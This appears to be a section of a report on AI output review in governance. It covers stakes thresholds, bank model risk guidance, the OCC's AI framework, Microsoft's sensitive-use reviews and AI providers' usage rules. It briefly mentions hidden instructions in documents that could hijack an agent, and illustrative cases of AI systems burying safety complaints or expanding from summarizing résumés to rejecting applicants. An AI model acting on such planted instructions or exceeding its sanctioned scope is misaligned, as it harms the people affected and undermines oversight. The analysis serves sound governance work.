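Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, used Colombian contracts from 2018 to early 2024 to distinguish understating a contract's value from splitting a purchase into smaller contracts. Colombian public bodies must hold an auction for every purchase, but the auctions become more complex above each of two thresholds. The thresholds depend on a body's budget, so the researchers could compare similar bodies with different thresholds. Understating was the main tactic at the lower threshold, while splitting seemed to dominate at the higher one, which is ten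 times as large. They attribute this to the extra auction that each additional contract requires, which is worth the trouble only when the contracts are big.

Ivars and Olave Cruz found little harm around the lower threshold. Manipulated contracts attracted as many bids as others, and the buyers paid less. Some officials who evade a rule may be avoiding paperwork that would have achieved nothing. A company that finds staff splitting orders should therefore ask whether its threshold is too low before it punishes them.

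Neither country's officials are a close match for Corrin's managers, and the Czech Republic had a poor record on favouritism in public contracts. But the incentive is similar wherever a rule creates work above a certain figure and the person who must do the work supplies that figure. If an AI system estimates a contract's value, an error in its output could exempt that output from review. Staff can also avoid a rule about AI output without splitting the order, by not mentioning that they used AI.

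### Influence before the decision

A manager at Corrin is about to sign a maintenance contract worth $18,000 a year, and an AI system summarizes it for her. The summary gives the price, the length of the contract and the notice period, but omits a clause that makes Corrin liable, without limit, for damage to the contractor's equipment. She relies on the summary to judge how much is at risk, and the review threshold is applied to the same figure, so the contract is treated as an $18,000 decision.

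Omissions are harder to correct than exaggerations. If an AI summary of a contract wrongly reports an unlimited liability, a reader will probably look for the clause and find the mistake. A reader has no reason to look when the summary leaves out an unlimited liability that is in the contract.

Sometimes managers make no decision that a threshold could apply to. Suppose another AI system sorts Corrin's customer complaints and files three reports of leaking acid under "minor defects". Managers read the weekly list of serious complaints and find nothing about the leaks. They have not approved anything, but the AI system has in effect decided that they won't discuss the leaks.

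Mozzarelli and Schneider (2026), in *AI and Strategic Decisions*, criticize European Union law on similar grounds. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to interpret the output, override it or stop the system. Mozzarelli and Schneider argue that this treats AI as a product whose output needs a safety check, and pays little attention to how people and the system reach a decision together. They make a legal argument and do not measure how often AI summaries omit something important. But they identify a real weakness in reviewing output alone, since a reviewer could confirm that every line of the maintenance contract summary was true and still miss the liability clause.

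### Stakes that appear later

A threshold applies when someone makes a decision, but the AI output behind that decision can become more important later. Suppose Corrin's warehouse uses an AI forecast of pump sales to place a $15,000 order for spare parts. Nobody reviews the forecast because the order is too small to justify it. Six months later, the finance team finds the forecast in a shared spreadsheet and uses it as the market growth figure when valuing the $200m competitor. Even if Corrin reviews the acquisition memo, the reviewer may check only the new calculations and assume the forecast is sound.

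Permissions can grow in the same way. The company in GRC Report's scenario widened its planning system's limits over a decade, each time after a run of successful decisions. No single extension seemed to give the system the choice of which plants to close.

Other people's reactions also affect the stakes. GRC Report suggests that employees and the public might accept the economic case for the closures and still object that the company let a software system choose the plants. It cites an EY survey of 18,152 people in 23 markets, in which 84% had recently used AI but 66% said human oversight remained essential. The survey did not cover plant closures in particular, as the article acknowledges. Still, a company can't be sure in advance which decisions will provoke this objection, so it can't write them all into a threshold.

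### Repairs and their limits

The most direct way to deal with many small decisions is to add related ones together. If Corrin counted all the agent's refunds towards one $250,000 limit, review would be required after 5,000 payments, about six and a half weeks into the year. The agent could waste at most $250,000 before a review, instead of $2m.

Cumulative limits work less well when a business is meant to spend large sums. Zillow was buying about 105 houses a day, worth roughly $42m in total. A cumulative limit of $10m would have triggered a review several times a day, and staff would soon have approved the purchases without checking them properly. A limit on accumulated losses would have been more useful, but Zillow could confirm a loss on a house only after selling it.

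Rules against splitting require staff to value the whole project. Czech law already had such a rule, and officials understated the value instead. Corrin could discourage understating by comparing each estimate with what it eventually paid. To find split orders, it could adapt the test that Ivars and Olave Cruz used, which treats contracts as parts of one purchase if the same buyer issued them with similar types, dates, values and durations. The test will also flag honest repeat orders, so someone has to check each match. Corrin could also review a random tenth of the decisions just below the line, so that staff couldn't be sure of avoiding review by staying under it.

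A company can also classify each use of AI instead of judging outputs one at a time. Corrin would assign the refund agent to a tier based on the $2m it pays out, and the contract summarizer to a tier based on the highest-stakes contract it might summarize. This helps with omissions, because the summarizer gets extra scrutiny even when a summary leaves out what makes the contract important. For the most important contracts, that scrutiny would have to include reading the original.

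A general-purpose chat assistant is much harder to classify, because one employee might use it to plan a staff party and another to estimate what a competitor is worth. Uses also change over time, so a company has to repeat the classification. The screening tool, for example, began by summarizing résumés and ended up rejecting applicants.

A novelty trigger requires review when something changes, whatever the amount. It could apply when a system handles a new type of decision, when someone alters its settings or permissions, or when staff reuse its output for a more important purpose. The last condition would have required review of the warehouse forecast, if the spreadsheet recorded where the figure came from. If the investors' account is right, a trigger for changed settings would have required review of Zillow's decision to raise its offers.

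Novelty triggers are more reliable for changes a company makes itself than for changes in the world around it. Corrin's software can record when someone raises the refund agent's spending limit, but no log shows when past sales stop being a good guide to future ones. People may also fail to act on an obvious change, as when Zillow went on buying houses even though everyone there knew about the pandemic.

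## What banks learned from managing model risk

Banks had to decide how closely to check automated estimates long before they had chatbots. A large lender may use one statistical model to estimate which borrowers will default, another to value its investments and hundreds more for other jobs, and an error in any of them can affect thousands of transactions. American regulators issued guidance on these models in 2011, replaced it in April 2026 and published a separate framework for AI that November. They want banks to test a model more thoroughly when more depends on it, and they let each bank decide which models need that extra testing. They have not asked banks to check every output above a given dollar amount.

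### The 2011 guidance

In 2011, the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the letter that came with it. A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted the guidance in 2017.

By 2011 banks were using models for more complex products and broader questions, such as how much risk a whole bank was running. Earlier guidance had concentrated on validation, but SR 11-7 also covered how banks build, use and oversee their models. The regulators warned that even skilled modelling and thorough validation could not eliminate model risk.

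Model risk is the potential for loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or is used wrongly. A model can be wrong because of bad data, a poor assumption or a programming mistake. Misuse is harder to notice because the model may contain no error. For example, a bank might build an accurate model of mortgage defaults from data on salaried employees, then apply it to people who run their own businesses. The calculations would still be correct, but the estimates could be badly off. The regulators pointed out that banks can also misuse a model by accident if they keep using it without updating it after their customers change.

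### How the controls work

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main controls from the guidance it replaced. Suppose a bank builds a model to estimate each mortgage applicant's chance of defaulting within a year.

A bank keeps an inventory, a central list of the models it is using or building. Each entry might record a model's purpose, owner, data source and known weaknesses. Without the list, the bank may not realize that a branch still relies on an abandoned model, or that six models depend on the same forecast of house prices.

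The bank then judges the model's materiality, or how much it matters, from its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much depends on the model, so a model that screens applicants for $20bn of mortgages has high exposure. A model that calculates the capital regulators require for a $50m portfolio has low exposure but an important purpose, and might get nearly as much attention. A forecast of how many customers will visit a branch on Friday ranks low on both. Banks commonly sort their models into tiers on this basis and apply the same level of scrutiny to every model in a tier.

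Banks normally validate a model before they first use it. Validators examine its design, including its assumptions and data, and then compare its estimates with actual outcomes. If the model gives 10,000 past borrowers a 2% chance each of defaulting, about 200 of them should have defaulted. If borrowers default independently, chance alone will seldom push the number above 230, so a count of 320 suggests that the model is too optimistic. But defaults rise together in a recession, so the validators would have to check for that before blaming the model.

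Once the model is in use, the bank monitors it by repeating the comparison as new results arrive, usually more often for more material models. A bank that urgently needs a model may start using it before validation ends, but the regulators then suggest limiting its uses or monitoring it more closely.

All of this depends on effective challenge, which means critical analysis by people who have expertise, independence and enough standing to get things changed. An analyst who finds a serious flaw in a model but can't delay its launch isn't providing effective challenge.

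In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC doubted that a model's users could provide this challenge alone. Users have little reason to dispute a result that benefits them, and they focus on the parts of a model that affect their performance figures or pay. They may also assume a model is safe because its results have been good so far. At Corrin, a division head who wants to buy the competitor is unlikely to question a sales forecast that supports the purchase.

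The 2011 guidance included oversight by the board and senior managers among the controls. Directors were responsible for making sure the system worked but did not have to inspect models themselves.

Even a bank that follows all of these steps does not check each output, such as every applicant's estimated chance of default. It relies on evidence that the model is right often enough, which it can collect because the model makes the same kind of estimate thousands of times.

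### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan, America's largest bank, lost billions of dollars on a portfolio whose risk it was measuring with a model that had passed review. The bank's Chief Investment Office held the portfolio, which consisted of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. One of the office's traders in London held such large positions that others in the market called him the London Whale. According to the SEC, the American securities regulator, JPMorgan disclosed on 10 May that it had lost about $2bn since the start of April. The losses eventually passed $6bn.

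The model estimated value at risk, a common measure of how much a portfolio might lose. A portfolio with a one-day value at risk of $100m at the 95% level should lose more than that on only about one trading day in 20. JPMorgan had recently replaced the office's model with one that understated the risk. A risk committee had approved the new model, according to CFO magazine's account of the bank's task force report.

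A US Senate subcommittee also investigated, and its report, as quoted in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, found that the model contained "flawed and untested components" and that someone had to upload key trading data by hand every day. The man who developed the model at the portfolio manager's request also operated it. He worked for the traders, not the risk managers, had never built a value-at-risk model before and was under pressure to finish quickly. According to Insider Monkey's summary, none of this broke the bank's policies.

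SR 11-7 had been in force for less than a year, and the office fell short on each part of effective challenge. The developer lacked expertise. Some risk managers told the task force that they did not feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices. The office's chief risk officer, who might have had the standing to intervene, was still learning the job while the traders built up their positions. The office's risk committee seldom met. JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) conceded that scrutiny had not kept pace and that the office had been poor at reporting problems upwards.

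It is hard to say how much of the loss a better model would have prevented, because the model did not choose the trades, and executives might have let the traders continue even if they had seen a higher risk figure. But a stakes threshold would have made no difference. The portfolio contained hundreds of billions of dollars of financial instruments, so it would have exceeded any plausible threshold, and the model did go through an approval process. As with Deloitte's report, making review compulsory would not have improved the quality of the review.

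### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2 (OCC Bulletin 2026-13). The new guidance is shorter and more explicit about what makes a model risky.

A bank first assesses a model's inherent risk, the likelihood of trouble that comes from the model itself. This risk is higher if the model is complex, rests on many assumptions or uses poor data. The bank then considers inherent risk in light of materiality, or how much its use of the model matters. A simple model that sets the price of every mortgage may present more overall risk than a complicated one that nobody uses for anything important. There is no formula for combining inherent risk and materiality. The Federal Reserve repeats the 2011 warning that a sound model can be very risky if people misuse it.

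Banks may need only to identify immaterial models, monitor their performance and watch for conditions that would make them material. At Corrin, someone watching for such conditions might have caught the warehouse forecast that was later used to value the competitor.

The regulators also want banks to look at aggregate risk, which arises when several models depend on one another or share data, assumptions or methods. If six models use the same forecast of house prices, one bad forecast can make all six wrong at once, even if each model's risk seemed acceptable when assessed separately.

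The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30bn in assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that has many complex models or does unusual business. The $30bn figure is a kind of stakes threshold, but it applies to the bank as a whole. The guidance gives no equivalent figure for when an individual model becomes material, even though banks can measure exposure in dollars.

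Two other changes weaken the controls, at least on paper. In the 2011 guidance, supervisors told all banks to make their policies consistent with it. Under the new guidance, supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not complying, although they can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The new guidance also does not mention boards of directors. It calls for banks to give named people clear responsibilities, but each bank can decide whether its directors have any.

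The regulators now put less emphasis on reporting lines too. In 2011 they wrote that people have more incentive to challenge a model the more separate they are from its developers. The 2026 guidance still calls for "sufficient independence", but adds that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on how the bank organizes its risk staff. A small bank with one good modeller may welcome that change. But JPMorgan's experience suggests that reporting lines matter, because someone who works for the traders is badly placed to tell them their risk is too high.

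For a company thinking about AI, the most important passage in the guidance is a footnote that excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI are still covered. The guidance therefore applies to a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants, but not to a chatbot that drafts the memo recommending the loan. The bank must choose controls for the chatbot through its own risk management.

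OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said in April that the regulators would seek public comment on banks' use of AI through a formal request for information "in the near future". The request was still only a plan in June, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and the regulators do not appear to have issued it by late November. The FDIC has made a separate request for comments on how it examines banks' computer systems, as FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports.

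### The OCC's framework for AI

On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*. The US government has used that term in place of "artificial intelligence" since an executive order published in October. Elsewhere it usually means a machine far more capable than any person, but the OCC applies it to everything from payment agents to tools that summarize documents. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved it.

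The framework is for the OCC's examiners, who inspect banks. Its main principle is that control could depend more on the consequences of an AI system's failure or misuse than on its technical sophistication, increasing as those consequences become more serious. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

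Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors that examiners may consider when they grade a use of AI. Four resemble the parts of stakes already described: the consequences of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, and the system's autonomy. The other three are how sensitive the data is, how well the bank can explain the output, and where the system came from. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) sets out the four illustrative tiers that result.

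| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly and at least partly on its own; hard to reverse; large effect on customers or finances | Agent that makes payments; instant credit decisions; release of payments held for suspected fraud |
| 2: High | Acts directly, or carries a lot of weight in a decision, while a person monitors it | AI-assisted loan assessment; messages that an agent sends to customers |
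| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision; a person must review the output; reversible; little sensitive data | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos; research help |
| 4: Low | Takes no direct action; people control it fully; no customer or financial data | Internal productivity tools; general questions from staff |

Applied to Corrin's decisions, this ranking can differ greatly from one based on price. Corrin's refund agent pays customers without anyone's approval, so it resembles the payment agent in tier 1, although each payment is only $50. The acquisition memo would probably go in tier 2 if the board gives it a lot of weight, or in tier 3 if the AI only summarizes documents for people who check the summaries. The refunds could therefore rank above a $200m purchase. That is reasonable for deciding which system needs the most day-to-day supervision, but much less helpful for deciding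 whether to check one unusual memo.

A company that borrowed the tiers could also end up reasoning in a circle, because the definition of tier 3 includes human review. Suppose Corrin puts the memo in tier 3 because a person will review it, then decides that tier 3 uses need only a light review. It has removed the reason for the lower tier. To avoid this, it could first grade each use as though nobody would check the output, then decide how much checking each use needs at that grade.

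The OCC has not attached a fixed set of controls to each tier or given examiners a scoring formula, as Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes. So even a tier 1 use does not automatically require a person to approve each action.

### Human oversight and risk appetite

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. A "human in the loop" reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, while a "human on the loop" monitors the system and can step in. Having a human in the loop is a form of mandatory review. The OCC defines the phrase more narrowly than COSO, which also applies it to sampling exceptions.

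Approval can still be worthless if the reviewer does little more than click, and Crowell & Moring report the OCC's concern about people whose role shrinks to "a nominal click". A reviewer may need the expertise, information, time and authority to reject or halt an action, according to Greenberg Traurig, and a high volume of approvals can make oversight ineffective. These conditions apply effective challenge to single outputs and add time as a requirement. If one Corrin employee had to approve all 110 of the refund agent's daily payments and spent four minutes on each, the job would take more than seven hours a day, and most people would soon spend less time on each payment.

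The framework also covers systems that start doing things beyond their intended purpose. A bank may document what a system is for, what it must not do, who may use it and which data it may read. Examiners may then treat activity outside those limits as a failure of control, even when the result looks reasonable. The résumé tool that began to rank applicants would have failed this test, however good its rankings were.

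Banks do not need a separate risk appetite for AI. The OCC reasons that AI changes risks that banks already manage, such as the risk of bad loans or of breaking the law, and it tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category. A bank that has decided how much risk of bad loans it will accept should apply the same limit whether a person or an AI system assesses the borrower. A bank may still choose to set an AI risk appetite, and Morrison Foerster lists this among the steps a board and senior managers may take, along with naming the executives responsible for AI and receiving reports on its important uses.

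The OCC's framework is voluntary, and the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) notes that examiners may still refer to it when they inspect a bank, so banks have a practical reason to read it.

### Britain and Canada

Other countries followed the American approach to model risk. According to the software company MathWorks, Canada's banking supervisor issued its guideline, E-23, in 2017, and Britain's supervisor published an early version of its own in 2018. A revised E-23 is due to take effect in May 2027.

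The British statement, SS1/23, seems to reach further than the new American guidance. *One inventory, one lifecycle*, published by Moody's, describes it as covering a wider range of decision-support tools, including AI components inside a larger process. A British bank would then find it harder to leave a tool out of its inventory by arguing that it isn't a conventional model. Moody's, which sells risk-management services to banks, argues that they should keep AI and older models in one inventory and add extra checks for AI. Keeping them separate could leave gaps, particularly when one product combines a statistical model with a newer kind of AI.

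### Where chatbots differ from bank models

A bank validates a model for a defined use. A mortgage model, for example, takes a fixed set of facts about an applicant and returns a probability, and the bank can test it on thousands of past borrowers whose outcomes it already knows. A chatbot has no fixed use, and good performance on one task is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

A company could validate each use of a tool instead of the whole tool. Corrin could approve its chat assistant for extracting notice periods from English-language supply contracts, after testing it on 500 contracts that lawyers had already read. Using it for German contracts would require a new test. This works for recurring jobs, but a formal validation before every unfamiliar question would be impractical. The approach also depends on staff staying within the approved use. An agent's records may show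 when it has exceeded its permissions, but an employee who pastes a German contract into a chat window may leave no record that anyone reads.

Bank models also stay the same until someone changes them, and when a bank builds its own, its staff make the changes. The vendor of an AI system can update it at any time, as happened to the legal team in COSO's example. Steptoe report that the OCC thinks one round of validation may not be enough for such systems, partly because updates change their behaviour and partly because the same question can produce different answers on different days. Vendors may also refuse to reveal their code or data. The problem gets worse when a vendor builds its product on another company's AI. A bank could then depend on a supplier it has no contract with, as Greenberg Traurig warn, and still have to answer to its regulator for the result.

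The regulators' advice on vendors is also becoming looser. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports a proposal to replace the current guidance, which many banks had read as strict rules, with a version that lets them match their checks to each vendor's risk. The new version would not be binding either. On 13 November the regulators gave the public more time to comment, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

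The most important difference is that a company may need to check individual outputs. Suppose validation shows that Corrin's assistant summarizes 97% of contracts correctly, and the finance team uses it on 60 of the competitor's contracts. If its errors are independent, the chance that all 60 summaries are right is 0.97^60, or about 16%. The team should expect roughly two bad summaries, and the validation result doesn't identify them.

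A bank with a mortgage model can tolerate that kind of ignorance. It knows that some of its estimates will be too low, so it charges all its borrowers a little more to cover the losses and doesn't need to know in advance who will default. Corrin can't spread its loss this way because it has no other acquisitions. If one of the bad summaries concerns the competitor's largest customer, Corrin may overpay for the company by tens of millions.

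Monitoring has a similar weakness. The bank finds out about defaults with no extra effort because the payments stop, but Corrin learns whether a summary was accurate only if someone reads the original contract, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

Still, much of what banks do carries over. With an inventory, Corrin would know which of its tools use AI, and it could use materiality to decide which to test first. Aggregate risk may matter even more than it does in banking, because so many products rely on a few companies' models. If the same model wrote the contract summaries, the sales forecast and the draft memo, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. COSO's suggestion to compare answers from independent AI models has the same problem, since two models trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

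Effective challenge is the banking practice that carries over best to AI-assisted decisions, because it depends on the people doing the review rather than the type of model. But banks mainly use it to review models, and a company that wants to catch errors in a single memo has to review the memo itself.

### The dispute over the 2026 changes

Banks had wanted SR 11-7 clarified more than abolished. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, told the White House that the guidance was nearly 15 years old but still an effective foundation for managing model risk, including the risk from AI. It thought clearer guidance would remove barriers to adopting AI. Earlier that month, the OCC had relaxed its approach to banks with less than $30bn in assets. ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025) reports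 that the agency would no longer criticize these banks solely for how often or how broadly they validated their models.

The exclusion of generative AI has drawn the most comment. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must sort out many AI problems on their own, especially those involving agents. The same publication's more sympathetic *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that regulators left generative AI out because it changes too fast for a fixed framework, not because it needs no governance. It also credits the new guidance with recognizing that a bank takes a risk by not using models. A lender that refused to use an accurate default model, for example, would probably make more bad loans, and an elaborate approval process can have the same effect if it makes staff give up on a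 good tool.

In June, examiners were already asking banks how they used AI in lending and in checks on customers, and were relying on existing frameworks that included model-risk management, according to CNA. By October, all three regulators were asking what limits banks place on AI agents, whether people take part in key decisions and how a bank would shut an agent down, according to another Reuters report, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Harker (2026) likewise argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

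Whether asking banks questions is enough depends on what regulators can do about a bad answer. Under standards that took effect on 2 November 2026, the OCC and the FDIC can issue a formal criticism called a "matter requiring attention" only for an actual violation of law or an imprudent practice that meets tests of material financial risk. Departing from the AI framework would not be enough, according to Crowell & Moring. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has urged the regulators to scrap their recent limits on supervisory criticism, which she thinks could prevent them from keeping up with risks from AI. Her objection is to the limits on supervision in general, not to SR 26-2 in particular, but it applies with some force to model risk, because the best time to criticize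 a bad model is before it loses money.

### Whether the controls reduce losses

The case for model-risk management rests largely on the judgement of people who work with it. The regulators say they based SR 26-2 on supervisory experience and industry comments, and they do not estimate the losses that SR 11-7 prevented over 15 years. The Consumer Bankers Association's praise carries some weight because banks pay for the controls. But the association is a trade group that was asking for looser guidance, and it gave an opinion of the controls without measuring what they achieved.

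Surveys mostly measure whether the controls exist. In research by Moody's with the trade publication Risk.net, 67% of investment banks, 58% of retail banks and 52% of commercial banks described their model governance as mature, meaning that they had a central inventory, defined tiers, independent validation and oversight. These figures are self-reported, and a bank could have all four controls and still approve a bad model.

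JPMorgan's losses show that a formal approval can fail, but one failure is weak evidence of how often approvals succeed. Successes are hard to count because when validators stop a bad mortgage model, nobody can be sure how many bad loans the bank would have made with it. A simple comparison between banks could also mislead, because banks with the most elaborate controls tend to have the most complicated models.

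Researchers might eventually get a better test by comparing banks just above the $30bn guide with banks just below it. But the guidance binds neither group, so the two might manage their models in much the same way. The OCC also uses $30bn to define a community bank and has eased several other requirements for banks below that size, so a difference in losses might have nothing to do with models.

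## Where companies, AI providers and lawmakers draw the line

Outside banking, companies have mostly had to decide for themselves how much AI output to check, and their answers differ widely. Their AI suppliers and some governments have also set rules, though mainly to protect people other than the company.

### How much output companies check

In July 2024 the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries for *The state of AI*, published in March 2025. Among respondents whose organizations used generative AI, 27% said employees reviewed all of its output before use, and a similar share said employees checked 20% or less. Respondents in law, consulting and other professional services were much more likely than the rest to report that employees checked everything.

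The survey asked how much output employees check, but not which output, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean a company is careless. If Corrin reviewed every acquisition memo and supplier comparison but only a few of its 40,000 refunds, it would fall into the group that checks 20% or less, and its policy might still be sensible. A high figure doesn't guarantee good review either, since a company that checks everything may check it badly.

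The figures are also old, and companies have since handed more work to agents, which can act without producing anything for an employee to read first. McKinsey's latest edition, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at companies with revenue above $1bn were using agents at scale, up from 27% a year earlier.

Respondents to that edition were asked whether their organization had determined how and when a model's output needs a human in the loop, which is closer to the idea of a threshold. "High performers," who attribute at least 5% of their organization's operating profit to AI and describe its value as significant, were more likely than others to say yes. CX Today's *McKinsey’s State Of AI* reports a similar gap in the 2025 edition.

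McKinsey's survey does not show that review rules raise profits. Only 92 respondents counted as high performers, so any percentage for that group has a margin of error of about ten points. The same people reported both the profits and the rules. Companies that already earn a lot from AI also have more money to spend on governing it, and more reason to. McKinsey has a commercial interest too, since it sells advice on adopting AI and presents the rules as one of several best practices. Half of the respondents in 2026 said AI helped them make better decisions, but Shaw and Nave's experiments suggest that such confidence can be misplaced.

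The surveys provide less information about who sets the rules. In 2024, 28% of respondents at organizations using AI told McKinsey that the chief executive was responsible for overseeing AI governance, and 17% named the board. Respondents named two leaders on average. These figures don't show in how many companies the chief executive or board has set a stakes threshold for review, because a leader may oversee AI governance without having set one.

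Many boards would struggle to set a review threshold because they don't know where their companies use AI. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), a guide from America's National Association of Corporate Directors, cites a survey of 211 public company directors. More than 62% said their boards set aside time to discuss AI, but only 21% said their boards had audited where the company was using it. The guide advises boards to ask managers for a map of the AI tools in use and the data each can reach. It also warns against "circular governance", in which the people being overseen dictate the terms of oversight. A board would run that risk if it relied on managers both to list the company's AI uses and to propose the review threshold.

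### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), Microsoft requires what it calls a Sensitive Use review when a project's foreseeable use or misuse could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The company's examples are a system that decides who gets healthcare first, safety alerts in a factory, and cameras in public places that could restrict people's right to assemble.

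At Microsoft, employees answer a few factual questions about what they are building, and software uses the answers to direct them to the relevant requirements. These questions are harder to evade than asking a team whether its own project is high-risk, although an employee can still give a wrong answer. Microsoft added quality checks on the process for this or a similar reason. Teams must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI of sensitive uses, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The company also keeps a list of restricted uses.

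The Office of Responsible AI reviews each case with the engineers or the staff who work with the customer. Above it, a council of senior executives, led jointly by Microsoft's president and chief technology officer, holds quarterly oversight meetings. The programme's leaders report regularly to a committee of the board. By this account, the directors oversee the system but leave the reviews to executives and their specialist staff.

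The reviewers have handled over 1,900 cases since 2019, including more than 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of the recent cases involved agents or other autonomous features, and nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers.

One case was Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings for an office worker. It qualified for review because it could act, which suggests that Microsoft interprets its three triggers broadly. The reviewers and a team of specialist testers identified the main risks, including inaccuracy and hidden instructions in documents that could hijack the agent. The developers tested for these and added safeguards. Cowork now needs the user's explicit approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the original instructions already gave permission. Under this exception, a manager who tells the agent to email all 200 of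 Corrin's suppliers may have approved the emails before the agent has written them.

A review can take much more work. More than 250 clinicians helped evaluate Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, and Microsoft initially released it only to selected American adults.

Microsoft breaks its 450 cases down by subject, not outcome, so it is hard to tell how often the reviews stop a project. Both cases it describes at length ended in a release. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports an earlier claim by the company that it had declined to build and deploy specific AI applications. A few refusals would show that the reviewers have some power, but not how many harmful projects got through. A review can also be worthwhile without blocking a launch if it leads to better safeguards.

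These reviews examine systems, so they are closer to validation than to the review of a single output. Microsoft has recently extended them to AI applications it buys from other companies. A team must check whether its planned use is restricted or sensitive. Restricted uses can't go ahead, and sensitive uses need a review. The team also records the remaining risks and its reasons for proceeding. Corrin could copy this part of the procedure without developing any AI of its own.

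Microsoft's practice for individual outputs varies by department. Its human resources staff use AI to draft replies to employees, and an adviser reviews and finalizes each one. The department says it handles 20% more cases as a result. If the number of advisers stayed the same, each case now takes about a sixth less time. The figure doesn't show whether that saving came entirely from faster research or partly from quicker checking.

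### What AI providers require of their customers

A company that uses a commercial AI model accepts the provider's rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". An action is high-stakes if it materially affects a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or other consequential interests. The sensitive areas include employment, housing, credit, insurance, medicine and law.

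The previous version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), referred to high-stakes "decisions". The new version also covers transactions, submissions and other steps, so it suits agents better. If an agent submits a family's housing application with the wrong income, the family may lose the home, even though most people wouldn't call the submission a decision.

OpenAI's policy applies to everyone who uses its services, and those who break it can lose access. But it sets no monetary threshold for review and doesn't specify what the human reviewer must do. It is more specific about advice that requires a licence, such as legal advice. Anyone who builds or offers a tool that gives others such advice, tailored to their circumstances, must appropriately involve a licensed professional.

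Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also sets stricter rules for uses with an elevated risk of harm. These rules are part of its *Usage Policy*, which binds direct customers, resellers and the end users of products that contain Claude. The 2025 *Usage policy update* gave legal, financial and employment uses as examples. For these uses, customers must keep a human in the loop and disclose that they are using AI. The update limited both requirements to output that reaches consumers, so they don't apply when one business deals with another.

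For high-risk uses, Anthropic requires a qualified professional in the relevant field to review content before it reaches consumers. Its help page *I'm planning to launch a product using Claude* gives the same advice about sensitive decisions.

The providers leave most other decisions to the customer. Microsoft, which both sells and uses AI services, tells customers to make sure outputs are reviewed and to write internal policies that reflect their own risk tolerance. This is reasonable, because a software company can't know how large a loss Corrin could survive. Providers also can't easily check whether anyone at Corrin read an output before acting on it. Their rules protect the public and the provider's reputation better than they protect the customer's money.

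### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, applies when a federal department uses software to make or support an administrative decision, such as whether to grant a permit. The department must complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using the system. The answers place the system at one of four levels, according to its likely effect on people's rights, health and economic interests and on the environment.

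| Level | Likely effect | Must a person make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | No |
| II | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | No |
| III | High; hard to reverse and lasting | Yes |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and permanent | Yes |

The line for human review therefore falls between levels II and III, and depends heavily on whether the government can undo the harm. The level also determines other safeguards. As first issued, the directive required approval from a department's most senior official for a level III system, and from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, for a level IV system. This resembles a company's delegation of authority, except that the required approval depends on the level of impact instead of a dollar amount.

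The questionnaire has two weaknesses that a company should avoid if it borrows the idea. Adding up points can hide a single grave danger, and safeguards lower the score. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk gets a 15% deduction from its impact score. A system that scored 55% would then fall from level III, which starts at 51%, to level II, where no person has to make the decision. The safeguards may justify that, but the department has in effect used them to remove the requirement for a human decision. The OCC's tiers allow similar reasoning.

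### European law

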